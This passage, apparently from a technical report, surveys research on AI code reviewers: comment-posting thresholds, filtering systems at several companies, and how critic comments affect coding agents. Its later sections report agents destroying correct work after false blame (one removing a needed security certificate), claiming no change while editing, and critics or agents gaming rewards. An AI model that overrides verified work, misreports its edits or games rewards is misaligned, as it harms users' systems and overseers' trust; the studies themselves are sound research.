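Keywords are a weak measure of usefulness too. A search for "runtime errors" would find the vague comment on the shop's `average_rating` function but miss the precise rewrite, which mentions `ZeroDivisionError` and the page failure. Chowdhury and colleagues checked the matched comments by hand, which might remove the vague comment, but the search would still have missed the precise one. The ratio is unstable for short reviews, since a pull request with one comment can score only 0% or 100%. The results also don't describe AI reviewers in general, because the most common bot, present in 36 of the 98 pull requests, was GitHub's security scanner.

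### The missing evidence on how many comments are too many

To set a limit on comments, a designer needs to know how the number of other comments affects the chance that somebody acts on a good one. No study described here measures this.

Two studies come close to measuring how the number of comments affects attention. In a survey by Newman and colleagues, reviewers who saw AI comments more often reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with reviews, but the correlation was only 0.08 and not statistically significant. The question was also about how often AI comments appeared, not how many each pull request had. In an experiment by Tufano and colleagues, GPT-4's reviews reported more than twice as many issues as the complete reviews, and developers took almost the same time with either. However, the complete reviews also described more serious problems, so the effect of number alone remains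 unknown.

A direct test would put the same important comment on similar pull requests and randomly vary how many others appear beside it, perhaps none, four or nineteen. Researchers would record whether the author fixed the problem described in that comment, how long the review took, and whether anyone found problems that no comment had mentioned. They would need to vary the comments' quality separately from their number, since nineteen warnings about real bugs might hold a reader's attention better than nineteen remarks about typos.

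The test would also have to last for weeks. One noisy review may waste only a few minutes, but a month of them could teach people to ignore later reviews, and a single session would be too short to measure that effect. Researchers could then reduce the number of comments and see whether people started paying attention again. Without such results, there is no measured basis for choosing a limit of five comments over ten.

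## Deciding which comments to post

Even without a measured limit on how many comments to post, a designer can ask whether each one is worth the reader's time. The formula from Trębacz and colleagues leads to a simple rule. Let q be the probability that a comment is right, b the time that a right comment saves, c the time that a wrong one wastes, and a the time it takes to read any comment. The expected value of posting the comment is

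q × b − (1 − q) × c − a.

Posting pays when this value is above zero, which means that q × (b + c) must be larger than c + a. The reviewer should therefore post the comment when

q > (c + a) ÷ (b + c).

Suppose that a wrong comment wastes 5 minutes and that reading any comment takes 1 minute. If a warning about a serious defect would save 30 minutes, the threshold is 6 ÷ 35, or 17%. If a nitpick would save 2 minutes, the threshold is 6 ÷ 7, or 86%. If a typo comment would save half a minute, the threshold is 6 ÷ 5.5, or 109%, so the comment isn't worth posting even when the reviewer is certain. The same is true of any comment that saves less time than it takes to read.

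A single confidence threshold for all comments therefore excludes some comments worth posting and allows some that waste time. With a threshold of 75%, an AI reviewer would hold back a serious warning that has a 40% chance of being right, although its value is 8 minutes (0.4 × 30 − 0.6 × 5 − 1). It would post a nitpick with an 80% chance of being right, although that comment takes 0.4 minutes more of the reader's time than it saves.

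Fatigue increases a, the attention each comment takes, as a review goes on. Suppose, for illustration, that the first comment takes 1 minute and each later one takes half a minute more than the one before. By the third comment, a is 2 minutes and the threshold for a nitpick reaches 100%. By the eleventh, a is 6 minutes, but the threshold for a serious defect has risen only to 31%. A long review should therefore contain only serious warnings.

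The rule is also unreliable unless q is calibrated, meaning that when a model gives many comments an 80% chance of being right, about 80% of them are. In practice, companies mostly use filters and records of how developers responded to similar comments instead of q and b.

### How ByteDance's reviewer filters its comments

BitsAI-CR, ByteDance's AI reviewer, looks for many possible problems and then discards a large part of what it finds. Sun, Xu and colleagues describe these steps:

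1. The system splits the diff into hunks and adds the surrounding function to each one, unless the function is too long. It labels every line as added, deleted or unchanged.
2. A language model trained on ByteDance's coding standards checks the code against 219 rules for five programming languages. Staff can block a category of rules without retraining the model.
3. A second trained model judges each comment and decides whether to keep it.
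4. The system converts the remaining comments into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, groups similar ones by cosine similarity, and keeps one comment from each group at random.
5. Staff check every week how often each rule's comments are correct and how often developers later change the lines they flag. If a rule's comments are usually correct but developers ignore them, staff consider removing the rule.

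The second model exists because the rule checker reports problems that don't exist, even after further training. In one case, its comment to a developer was to remove an underscore from the name `basicInfoInstantHome`, which has none.

The researchers trained this filter in three ways and compared the results on 400 further examples. A filter that answered only yes or no reached 63.3% precision. One that reasoned before answering reached 65.8%, but took 31 seconds per comment. One trained to answer first and then give its reasons reached 77.1%. It took 1.7 seconds per comment, because the system needs only the first word of the answer. Learning to give reasons apparently improved the filter's decisions even when it did not write the reasons out. ByteDance chose this version, although its recall was 69%, compared with 82% for the version that reasoned first.

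In daily use, the filtered comments reached a peak weekly precision of 75.0% during an 18-week period, while the rule checker alone reached 62.6%. Both models improved over those weeks, so an ablation, which compares the same system with and without one part, is a fairer test of the filter. Sun, Xu and colleagues ran both versions on 1,397 code samples, of which 767 broke a rule. The counts of discarded comments in this table are calculated from their percentages.

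| Kind of problem | Precision without → with filter | Recall without → with filter | Comments discarded | Correct ones among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code defects | 53.9% → 68.9% | 43.7% → 33.8% | 97 | 30 |
| Maintainability and readability | 58.1% → 63.6% | 46.7% → 43.3% | 47 | 13 |
| Security | 58.8% → 61.3% | 47.6% → 45.2% | 3 | 1 |
| Performance | 72.0% → 72.0% | 45.0% → 45.0% | 0 | 0 |
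| All | 57.0% → 65.6% | 45.5% → 39.8% | 147 | 44 |

The paper reports this result inconsistently. Its text gives an increase in precision from 54.5% to 67.1% with the filter, but its list of lessons gives 60% to 75%. The figures in the table are the most reliable, because the four categories add up exactly to the totals.

The filter reduced recall most for defects, the category where a missed problem is likely to do the most harm. With the values assumed earlier, discarding the 97 comments about defects saved 432 minutes of reading and false alarms, but lost 30 correct warnings that would have saved 900 minutes. The filter would about break even if each correct warning saved only 14 minutes. For maintainability, where a correct comment might save 2 minutes, the filter saved 217 minutes and lost 26. A filter that works well for readability comments can therefore be too strict for warnings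 about crashes. These figures are only illustrative, partly because a language model judged which comments were correct.

Removing rules each week deals with comments that are correct but unwanted. For example, one developer gave a thumbs-down to a comment criticizing a hard-coded 100, although Go's coding standards discourage hard-coding numbers. In a survey of 137 users, slightly more people complained about correct but unnecessary comments (12.4%) than about incorrect ones (10.9%).

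Developers changed only about 15% of the Go code that BitsAI-CR flagged during the first ten weeks, even as its precision rose. This share, which ByteDance calls the Outdated Rate, reached about 20% after the company added rules and 26.7% after it began removing unpopular ones in week 14. The rate for human reviewers at ByteDance ranged from 35% to 46%. Removing rules that developers ignore raises the average even if they respond to the remaining comments as before, but it does spare them the comments they would have ignored.

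Developers' responses are a poor guide to how much a rule matters, though. They changed the code after 31.5% of comments about spelling, but after only 11.5% of comments about SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker send commands to a database. The second figure is uncertain because it could come from just 3 changes after 26 comments. Still, a company that removed rules based only on how often developers changed the code could remove an important security check.

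### Separate scores for nitpicks, false problems and severity

*Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for the short-video company Kuaishou in which a model scores every comment from 1 to 7 on three questions: whether it is a nitpick, whether the problem is real, and how severe the problem is. A low score means a nitpick, a false problem or a minor issue, so the scores record why a comment should be dropped, which a yes-or-no filter doesn't do.

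The system discards comments that score 4 or less on either of the first two questions and ranks the rest by severity. Three copies of the reviewer can examine the same code. Another model then merges their comments and drops any that only one copy made. Finally, a validator checks the code again and rescores the remaining comments.

Lu and colleagues tested the system on old C++ changes that had caused losses for the company. Their percentages imply 45 test cases. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model they tried, and shows how often the system reported the bug that caused the loss. The false alarm rate includes irrelevant comments as well as wrong ones, so it isn't comparable with ByteDance's precision.

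| Comments kept | Costly bug reported | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| All comments from one reviewer | 37.0% | 94.4% |
| Those that passed the nitpick and false-problem scores | 33.3% | 92.0% |
| The ten most severe of these | 32.6% | 91.1% |
| The five most severe | 25.9% | 90.2% |
| The three most severe | 17.8% | 90.0% |
| Merged comments from three reviewers | 31.1% | 87.8% |
| Merged comments that passed the validator | 20.0% | 75.4% |

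Keeping three comments instead of ten lost almost half of the costly bugs and hardly changed the false alarm rate. If the severity scores had put the costly bugs near the top, the shorter list would have been more accurate. Limiting the number of comments saves reading time, but if the ranking is poor, it discards good comments at about the same rate as bad ones.

The validator lowered the false alarm rate much more, but the number of costly bugs reported fell from 14 to 9. The number lost also depended on the model. With the smaller Llama 3.1 70B, the validator filtered out eight of the nine costly bugs that the earlier steps had kept. With Mistral Large, it filtered out none and lowered the false alarm rate from 91.1% to 87.1%. All of these models date from 2024, so the rates themselves are weak evidence about current systems.

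Lu and colleagues judge the steps by an index that gives missed bugs and false alarms similar weight. The validator improved the largest model's score on that index, but every bug in the test had already cost the company money. If missing such a bug does far more harm than reading several false alarms, the version without the validator could be better.

### How well a second model detects wrong comments

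Both companies' systems rely on a model to recognise wrong comments. *CRJudgeBench* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability with 1,199 comments on open-source Python projects, of which 435 were technically wrong. Only 65 of the wrong comments came from real reviewers. The researchers made the other 370 from correct comments by reversing a statement, replacing the name of a piece of code, or moving the comment to a different part of the pull request.

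Each model ran as an agent that could search the project before classifying a comment as correct or wrong. On the 359 test comments, the best general model, GLM-5.3, accepted 98.7% of the correct comments but detected only 20.8% of the wrong ones. Claude Opus 5 detected 11.5% and GPT-5.5 detected 9.2%. Sentinel, a smaller model that Pan and colleagues trained for the task, detected 37.7% and also accepted 98.7% of the correct comments. During training, a stronger model was given the right answers and generated hints about what evidence Sentinel should look for next.

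Suppose an AI reviewer writes 100 comments and 60 are right. A filter with GLM-5.3's rates would remove about 8 of the 40 wrong comments and 1 right one, raising precision from 60% to about 65%. A filter with Sentinel's rates would remove about 15 wrong comments and raise precision to about 70%. Both filters would lower recall very little, but they would let most of the wrong comments through.

Real mistakes may be easier or harder to detect than these edited ones. A model given the comment "These imports are used" beside unused imports may interpret "used" as "unused" and accept the comment. Pan and colleagues found that models sometimes corrected a comment's error and then approved the corrected version, and they counted these errors as detected. Every model accepted at least 85.5% of the test comments, although only 63.8% were correct. Designers who use a second model as a filter should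 therefore test it on comments known to be wrong, because a filter that accepts nearly every comment can look accurate when most comments are right.

### CriticGPT and the number of problems to report

CriticGPT, the 2024 critic from McAleese and colleagues, can be adjusted to trade missed bugs against false claims. To train it, contractors first planted bugs in ChatGPT's answers. They kept the bugs subtle by checking that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts.

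The contractors then compared four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one based on their own description of the bug, and rated the overall quality of each. A reward model learned to predict these ratings, and the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a GPT-4 model to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. Critics trained without the planted bugs performed much worse, probably because raters disagreed more when they had no known bug to look for.

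Training made CriticGPT cautious, so that it made fewer false claims but could miss more problems. To control this, McAleese and colleagues added a search. The program makes the model quote a passage of the answer and comment on it, samples four versions, keeps the best two, and continues from those. After four rounds it has 28 critiques, and it selects the one with the highest value of

reward model score + length modifier × number of quoted passages.

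Suppose one critique quotes two passages and scores 1.0, while another quotes five and scores 0.4. With a length modifier of 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the program selects the short critique. With a modifier of 0.3, they are 1.6 and 1.9, so it selects the long one. A higher modifier finds more of the real problems but also more nitpicks and invented bugs. Lowering the modifier has the same effect as raising a, the penalty for taking up attention, in the posting rule.

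The standard setting produced four quoted passages on average. At that setting, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons on code with bugs ChatGPT had made by itself. Contractors from the same pool wrote the human critiques, spending a median of about 50 minutes on each. McAleese and colleagues say better reviewers surely exist, so the result doesn't show that CriticGPT could beat an expert.

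Other contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could edit, delete or add to them. These teams wrote more complete critiques than people working alone, but with more nitpicks and invented problems. Their critiques were about as complete as those from CriticGPT alone and contained fewer invented problems. The contractors often deleted comments and seldom added any, so they mostly acted as a filter. Raters preferred the teams' critiques to those of unaided people in 60% of comparisons, about the same rate as for CriticGPT alone.

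CriticGPT's designers also gave contractors two solutions to a hard programming-contest problem and asked which one was correct. An early critic did not help significantly because it could not find the bugs. No rule for selecting comments can help when the critic has not noticed the problem.

Better access to evidence can improve both precision and recall, while a filter usually improves one and worsens the other. Trębacz and colleagues report that CriticGPT was unsuitable for everyday use, and that OpenAI's later reviewer can search the whole project and run code. With these abilities, GPT-5 found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than it did with only the diff.

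Researchers have also trained critics without asking people to rate each critique. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewarded a critic when another model used its feedback to correct a program. Repeated rounds of criticism and revision improved results on difficult coding benchmarks by up to 106%. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) describes small critics that give larger coding agents high-level advice while the agents work. With this advice, the share of real GitHub issues solved rose by between 5.6% and 16.0% across six agents.

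These results show that critics can help other models, but they are weaker evidence about which comments a person should see. A reward for corrected code doesn't account for how much of a reader's attention the comments take. The critics in *Steer, Don't Solve* also comment every five or ten steps whether or not the agent needs help, and the paper suggests training them to choose when to comment as future work.

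### What companies aim for

OpenAI, GitHub and Uber say they prefer fewer, better comments, while Anthropic emphasises thorough reviews. Of the four, only Uber gives a numerical target. The table also includes ByteDance. A dash means the company's account contains no figure.

| Company | Published target or result | Share of reviews without comments |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Precision before recall | 64% of pull requests that its cloud agent wrote entirely |
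| GitHub | Comments that developers can act on | 29% of all reviews |
| Anthropic | Developers marked under 1% of findings as incorrect | 69% of pull requests under 50 lines, 16% of those over 1,000 |
| Uber | Target: more than 75% of comments rated useful | – |
| ByteDance | Each rule should reach about 65% precision and a 25% Outdated Rate | – |

GitHub sums up its policy for Copilot as "Silence is better than noise." Copilot posts about five comments per review on average and combines repeated instances of the same mistake into one comment. In May 2026, GitHub also added labels that mark each comment as high, medium or low severity. Readers can use the labels to do part of the selection themselves, starting with the serious comments and ignoring the rest when time is short.

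OpenAI also lets developers change the balance. According to Trębacz and colleagues, the most basic control is how many issues the system reports. A team can ask for all possible issues or only for serious bugs that the developer would surely want to fix. It can put these instructions in a project file so that the system reviews experimental scripts and important services differently.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a slower method. Several agents look for bugs at the same time, check each other's findings to remove false positives, and rank what remains by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes and usually costs $15 to $25. The share of Anthropic's own pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced this method. Developers marked under 1% of findings as incorrect, but they may have ignored some false findings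 without marking them, so the true share could be higher.

Uber comes closest to using separate thresholds for different kinds of comment. In *uReview* (Roy Choudhary, Mahajan and Bond, 2025), one model writes comments and another gives each a confidence score. The score a comment needs depends on the programming language, the kind of problem, and which of three specialised assistants wrote it. The system then merges overlapping comments and suppresses categories that developers have disliked. Developers gave poor ratings to comments about readability, style, minor logging changes and small performance gains, and better ones to comments about bugs and missing error handling. uReview also skips configuration files, automatically generated code and experimental folders.

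Uber says that developers addressed 65% of uReview's comments, compared with 51% of human reviewers' comments. The comparison favours uReview because it can leave design questions to people and post only on subjects where developers usually agree. Roy Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that uReview is much better at finding bugs than at judging a system's design. According to a later talk summary from AI Engineer (2026), Uber now collects comments from several generators before rating, filtering and merging them, so the filter has even more to remove.

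Independent checks of these claims are rare. Chowdhury and colleagues studied pull requests that developers closed without merging and found that, on average, only 19.8% of Copilot's comments on a pull request contained keywords about serious or important problems. GitHub's description of Copilot's comments suggests a much higher share, but counting keywords is too crude to refute that description.

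The shares of silent reviews are also hard to judge, because a reviewer may post nothing either when the code has no problem worth mentioning or when it has missed one. To distinguish these cases, a company would have to examine a sample of the pull requests without comments and report how many contained serious bugs. None of these accounts includes that figure.

### When silence costs more than noise

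Companies can easily underestimate the harm of withholding useful comments. A developer can give a false alarm a thumbs-down within a minute, but nobody can rate a warning that never appeared. The missed bug may surface months later, and the team may never connect it with the review. A company that adjusts its reviewer based on developers' reactions will therefore tend to make it post too few comments. Sun, Xu and colleagues say they measured precision instead of recall partly because it is hard to find every real problem. This is practical, but it leaves the missed defects uncounted.

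Missed defects can be expensive. According to Kuaishou's records for 2022, 30% of its most serious incidents, each with losses above $350,000, came from simple faults that inadequate reviews had failed to catch. The danger is greater if people trust the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could treat a review without comments as a guarantee of safety.

A dangerous change can also look harmless. Anthropic describes a one-line change to one of its services that would normally have been approved quickly. Its AI reviewer marked the line as critical because it would have broken the service's authentication, and the engineer later said they would not have noticed the problem. A reviewer that avoided nitpicks by staying silent on small changes would have missed it.

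*CR-Bench* gives some idea of the downsides of higher recall. In this study, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) traced known bugs in open-source projects back to the pull requests that introduced them, and checked 174 cases by hand. They had GPT-5.2 review each pull request in a single pass, then tried a version that repeatedly asked it to look for bugs it had missed.

| Result with GPT-5.2 | Single pass | Repeated search |
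|---|---|---|
| Known bugs found | 27.0% | 32.8% |
| Comments that were useful | 83.6% | 66.1% |
| Useful comments per noisy one | 5.1 | 1.95 |

These percentages imply that the repeated search found 57 bugs instead of 47 and produced about 379 noisy comments instead of 216, which is about 16 more noisy comments for each additional bug. If each noisy comment takes 6 minutes to read and disprove, that is about 98 minutes of wasted time per additional bug. With the smaller GPT-5-mini, each additional bug came with about 35 noisy comments, which would waste three and a half hours.

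An hour and a half is too long to spend on a misaligned button, but it is well worth spending on a flaw that exposes customers' passwords. Pereira and colleagues recommend the repeated search for security audits and risky restructuring of code. Their estimate of noise is rough because a language model sorted the comments. The study also doesn't include the effect of noise on later reviews.

The posting rule supports their advice. Suppose the shop from the earlier examples changes its payment code, and a bug that charges customers twice would take ten hours to put right. With the other figures unchanged, the threshold for a warning is 6 ÷ 605, or about 1%. A suspicion with only a 5% chance of being right would be worth posting unless it took more than about 25 minutes of the reader's attention.

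Nineteen out of twenty such warnings would be false, and developers who saw them in every review would soon stop reading. The shop could instead keep its ordinary reviews strict and run a separate, more sensitive review whenever somebody changes the payment code. The person assigned to that review would expect false alarms and have time set aside to check them.

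## When an AI agent receives the comments

An AI agent can't disregard a review comment that seems wrong as easily as a person can, because the system adds the comment to the agent's context, the text from which the language model produces its next step. The comment stays there while the agent works and can influence everything it does afterwards.

A bad comment mostly wastes a human reader's time, but it can lead an agent to break code that was already correct. An agent might apply the false comment about `int()` at once and corrupt the ratings, whereas a developer who knows the shop's database would dismiss it.

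### An accurate critic that made agents worse

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a critic interrupts agents mid-task. They trained a small language model to estimate how likely a run is to fail, using steps from earlier runs labelled by whether the run eventually succeeded. On tasks it had not seen, this critic reached an AUROC (also called AUC) of 0.94, meaning that it scored a random step from a failed run as riskier than one from a successful run 94% of the time.

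When the estimated chance of failure passed 60%, the system intervened with either a rollback or an append. A rollback undid the agent's last action and let it try again. An append left the action in place and added a message that the critic predicted failure and that the agent should reconsider. The researchers tested four variants, using each method with the critic's raw probabilities and with calibrated ones.

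The tests used agents built on three models. HotPotQA has questions that combine facts from several articles, GAIA has research tasks that need web access and other tools, and ALFWorld has household chores in a text-based simulation. The table gives success rates and the change in percentage points calculated from them.

| Benchmark | Agent's model | No critic | Best variant | Worst variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
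| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% (−2.3) | 49.7% (−7.3) |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% (0.0) | 66.7% (−3.6) |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% (−25.5) | 34.7% (−29.3) |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% (−4.4) | 8.9% (−10.0) |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% (−3.3) | 23.3% (−11.1) |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% (−30.0) | 12.2% (−34.5) |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% (+2.8) | 6.9% (+1.1) |
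| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% (+1.1) | 13.4% (−1.3) |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% (+0.5) | 15.3% (−0.8) |

Even with the best variant for each agent, the results ranged from a loss of 30 points to a gain of 2.8 points. The critic never helped on HotPotQA or GAIA. It helped a little on ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed without it.

### Recoveries and disruptions

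An intervention can rescue a run that would have failed, which Vasudev and colleagues call a recovery, or ruin one that would have succeeded, which they call a disruption. Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails without the critic. Let r be the share of those failures that the critic turns into successes, and d the share of the successes that it turns into failures. The critic then adds p × r to the success rate and removes (1 − p) × d, so the change is

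p × r − (1 − p) × d.

This is positive when p × r is larger than (1 − p) × d. Moving the terms with p to one side gives p × (r + d) > d, so the critic helps when

p > d ÷ (r + d).

In one round of 100 HotPotQA questions with Qwen-3-8B, for example, the agent failed 42 on its own. With the critic, it recovered 7 of those but lost 11 of the 58 it had answered correctly, so r is 17%, d is 19% and the threshold is 53%. The 42% failure rate is below that threshold, and the critic lowered the agent's score by 4 points.

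The formula has no term for the critic's accuracy, which matters only through r and d. AUROC is a poor guide to either, because it measures how well a critic ranks steps, not how often it raises an alarm. In that same round, the critic intervened at least three times on 78 of the 100 questions, and at least 36 of those must have been questions the agent could answer alone. Raising or lowering the 60% threshold didn't solve the problem, since even the best setting left the agent 3 points worse off than with no critic.

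Vasudev and colleagues therefore propose piloting a critic before using it. A team runs the agent on 50 to 100 tasks with and without the critic, calculates p, r and d, and adopts the critic only if p is comfortably above the threshold. Their own pilot used 50 ALFWorld tasks and found p = 0.89, r = 0.12 and d = 0.56. Since p is above the threshold of 0.56 ÷ 0.68, or 0.82, the critic should help, with an expected gain of 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 points. The pilot measured a gain of 4.7 points, and the best variant gained 2.8 points on the full set of 202 tasks.

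The pilot predicted the direction correctly, but this is a single case, and a 50-task pilot is small. The agent failed 89% of the time, so the critic had few successes to disrupt. The reported rates are consistent with 150 runs, where 16 succeeded without the critic and the critic disrupted 9 of those 16. Two more or fewer disrupted runs would therefore shift d by 12 points.

Luck also affects the counts. Keeping the better of two attempts at each HotPotQA question would raise Qwen-3-8B's success rate by 11 points, so many results change from one run to the next without any critic. A second run without the critic would show how many of the recoveries and disruptions come from luck.

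### Why the interruptions did harm

Every disruption came from an intervention in the first two steps of runs where the agent would otherwise have succeeded almost immediately. In one run, the agent had to name the star of the sitcom *Roseanne* who appears in *Scream 2*. It had the right answer, Laurie Metcalf, from the start. The critic interrupted, the agent began a search, the critic interrupted that too, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. With MiniMax-M2.1, the share of HotPotQA runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

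Interruptions seem to do harm whatever prompts them. Qwen-3-8B answered 57% of the questions correctly when left alone, 51% when the critic interrupted it, and 49% when it was interrupted at random about as often. Accuracy was 53% when interventions were allowed only after the fifth step. But on ALFWorld the same delay removed the gain, so delaying interventions isn't a safe rule for every task.

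The critic in this experiment gave the agent much less than a review comment does. It only issued a warning or an undo, with no reason or location, so the agent had to guess what was wrong. In Vijayvargiya and Lokesh's experiment, agents recovered more often when messages named the faulty value. Vasudev and colleagues also tried a longer message, written by the agent's own model. It raised Qwen-3-8B's result from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% without a critic, and lowered MiniMax-M2.1's from 36.7% to 24.7%. The agent's own model had no outside evidence to add, so this was a weak test of how much a good explanation can help. The agents also ran on models from around 2025, one of them very small, and newer models may cope better with interruptions.

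### Following comments that are wrong

A comment that gives a location and a false reason can do more damage than a vague warning. In *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026) gave five models 538 short Python programs with bugs. Each model tried to fix every program three times, once with a correct diagnosis, once with a plausible diagnosis that blamed the wrong part of the code, and once with none. All five did best with the correct diagnosis, and the three open models did worse with the wrong diagnosis than with none.

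The researchers also asked the same models just to judge whether each wrong diagnosis was correct. The models mostly recognised that it wasn't, yet they still made more errors when they were given that diagnosis and had to fix the code. A model that can spot a bad comment therefore won't necessarily ignore it.

Repeated bad advice made things worse. The researchers gave the models up to five rounds of wrong advice, each with a failing test, on programs that a wrong diagnosis had already damaged. The models were no more likely to reject the advice in the last round than in the first. When the bad advice stopped and the models had five rounds to work on their own, most of the programs never got back even to the state of the original buggy version.

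Newer agents can also abandon finished work. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) built 365 tasks in which an agent has correct, verified work and then receives a message that falsely blames it for a later problem. The workspace contains evidence supporting the work, but the facts that would settle the matter are in systems the agent can't reach. The right response is to leave the work alone and ask for evidence.

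Across 14 models running in Claude Code, the share of runs in which the agent damaged the work ranged from 12.5% (Claude Sonnet 5) to 60.1% (MiniMax-M2.7), with GPT-5.6 Sol at 48.2%. In one task, a manager blamed a website's security certificate for a fault. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that the service needed the certificate and that there was no replacement, but removed it anyway, which took the site's secure connection offline. Claude Opus 5 damaged the work in 19.7% of runs, and in more than half of those it had already cited the evidence that supported the work.

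Mao and colleagues told agents not to undo verified work without new evidence that they could check. This rule cut the share of damaged runs from 41.9% to 13.2% for the two models tested. A gate cut the share to 11.9% by blocking destructive commands until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed the command. However, every accusation in the benchmark is false, so an agent that rejected all criticism would get a perfect score. The results don't show how many justified corrections the rule would block.

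An agent may also keep acting on comments when there is nothing left to fix. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026) had Codex and Claude Code refactor each of 60 small, clean Java projects ten times, without naming a problem. Nearly all the improvement in code quality came in the first round. Yet across five models, the agents left the code alone in only 454 of 3,000 rounds, and on the smaller programs they rewrote the equivalent of 8 to 31 times the original code before they first stopped.

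A keyword search found about 600 replies in which an agent said no change was needed, but in 28% of them the agent had edited the code in the same round. Some of these may be search errors, since the researchers counted such replies as false positives when they tested the search. The simulated user was also unusually persistent. Still, an AI reviewer that always finds one more nitpick could have much the same effect, since an agent might keep rewriting when a human author would lose patience.

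*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) cites studies of agent-written pull requests in which AI reviewers' suggestions were adopted far less often than human reviewers' suggestions. People often decide what happens to those pull requests, so the low adoption doesn't show that agents are good at judging comments.

### Comments on finished work

A comment that arrives after the agent has finished cannot disrupt its work midway, and the system can keep the original in case the revision is worse. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a trial on 500 real GitHub issues from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. An agent wrote a patch for each issue, and a review with prepared guidance then led to a revised patch. The review fixed 8 failing patches and broke 2 working ones. Another 405 patches passed both before and after the review.

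If the remaining 85 failed both times, p is 18.6%, r is 8.6% and d is 0.5%. p is then above the threshold of about 5%, so the review helps even though the agent usually succeeds without it. The gain is 1.2 points, and the agent was not allowed to run tests while writing its patches, which probably left more for the review to find. In a smaller comparison on 44 issues, the original patches and those revised with the guidance each solved 33, while those revised after an ordinary review solved 32. The tasks and models differ from those in *The Intervention Paradox*, so timing may explain only part of the low disruption rate.

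The other option is to let the agent make a second attempt and have the critic choose between the two. Vasudev and colleagues calculated that on HotPotQA, perfect choices between two finished attempts would add 6.7 to 11.0 points, compared with 4.0 to 7.7 for a critic that interrupted only runs that were going to fail. Both figures are unrealistic because no critic is perfect. When one attempt had succeeded and the other had failed, the real critic picked the right one in 7 of 11 cases for GLM-4.7 and 2 of 8 for Qwen-3-8B. These samples are tiny, but they don't suggest that choosing is easy.

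Choosing is simpler when a program can score the results. *ReLook* (2025), a method for training agents that build web pages, keeps a revision only if it scores higher than the best version so far. An earlier design penalised revisions that made a page worse, but the agent learned to avoid the penalty by revising less often.

### Critics rewarded for what the agent does next

The critic in *The Intervention Paradox* learned to predict failure, but nothing in its training depended on whether its interruptions helped. Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, trained a critic called Caddie on exactly that. The training works as follows:

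1. An agent starts a task, and the system pauses it at a random step.
2. The critic writes 16 different comments on the run so far, each with an analysis and some advice.
3. The agent continues from the same point 16 times, once with each comment.
4. A comment scores 1 if the agent then completes the task and 0 if it doesn't.
5. The system compares each score with the group's average and adjusts the critic to write more comments like the successful ones.

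The adjustment depends on (score − average) ÷ standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 comments lead to success, the average score is 0.25, so each successful comment gets about +1.7 and each of the others gets about −0.6. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, the choice of comment made no visible difference, and the system discards the group.

After training, the agent decides when to ask the critic for help, up to three times per task. The table compares Caddie with critics that received instructions but no such training. MuSiQue is another set of questions that each require several facts, and here the source passages are supplied.

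| Agent's model and task | No critic | Untrained Qwen3-4B critic | Kimi K3 as critic | Caddie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MuSiQue | 21.6% | 23.3% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, ALFWorld | 23.8% | 20.2% | 30.2% | 49.7% |
| Kimi K3, MuSiQue | 38.6% | 34.4% | 30.2% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, airline customer service | 74.4% | 74.4% | 62.5% | 78.1% |

Caddie is based on Qwen3-4B, so the gap between the second and fourth columns comes from the training. Comments from Kimi K3, a much larger model without that training, sometimes lowered success rates. On MuSiQue, they lowered Kimi K3's own success rate by 8 points, while Caddie's comments raised it by 12. Caddie's airline gain is within the margin of error, and in one other test a version of Caddie lowered a stronger agent's success rate by about 4 points.

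Agents benefited from different advice, so the same comment could help one and distract another. On web research tasks, the small Qwen3-4B tended to stop too early and gained most from suggestions to search further, while Qwen3.8-27B tended to keep searching after it had enough evidence and gained most from being told to answer.

Polezhaev and colleagues acknowledge that when a critic is rewarded for the final result on a task that needs no tools, it can earn the reward by solving the task and handing over the answer. *Steer, Don't Solve* avoids this by forbidding its critics to suggest specific code or commands. It trains them on comments that another model judged correct and clear, not on task results. Its critics help even though they comment on a fixed schedule. This fits the formula, since one of the agents solved only 8.8% of issues alone, which left few successes for comments to spoil.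 The critics also never interrupted the first few steps.

Rewarding a critic only for revisions can also fail to protect correct answers. According to *Critique-RL* (2025), one such reward made a critic so cautious that it encouraged the other model to keep its answers, right or wrong. A reward for corrected answers led to more corrections but did little to stop the model from abandoning right answers. In the formula, r rose and d stayed the same. *Critique-RL* therefore first trains the critic to judge whether an answer is correct, then rewards it for revisions.

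*ReCrit* (2026) instead trains the model that receives the comments. The model answers a science question, gets a randomly chosen supportive, neutral or opposing comment, and answers again. The reward treats correcting a mistake differently from being right both times, and giving up a right answer under criticism differently from being wrong both times.

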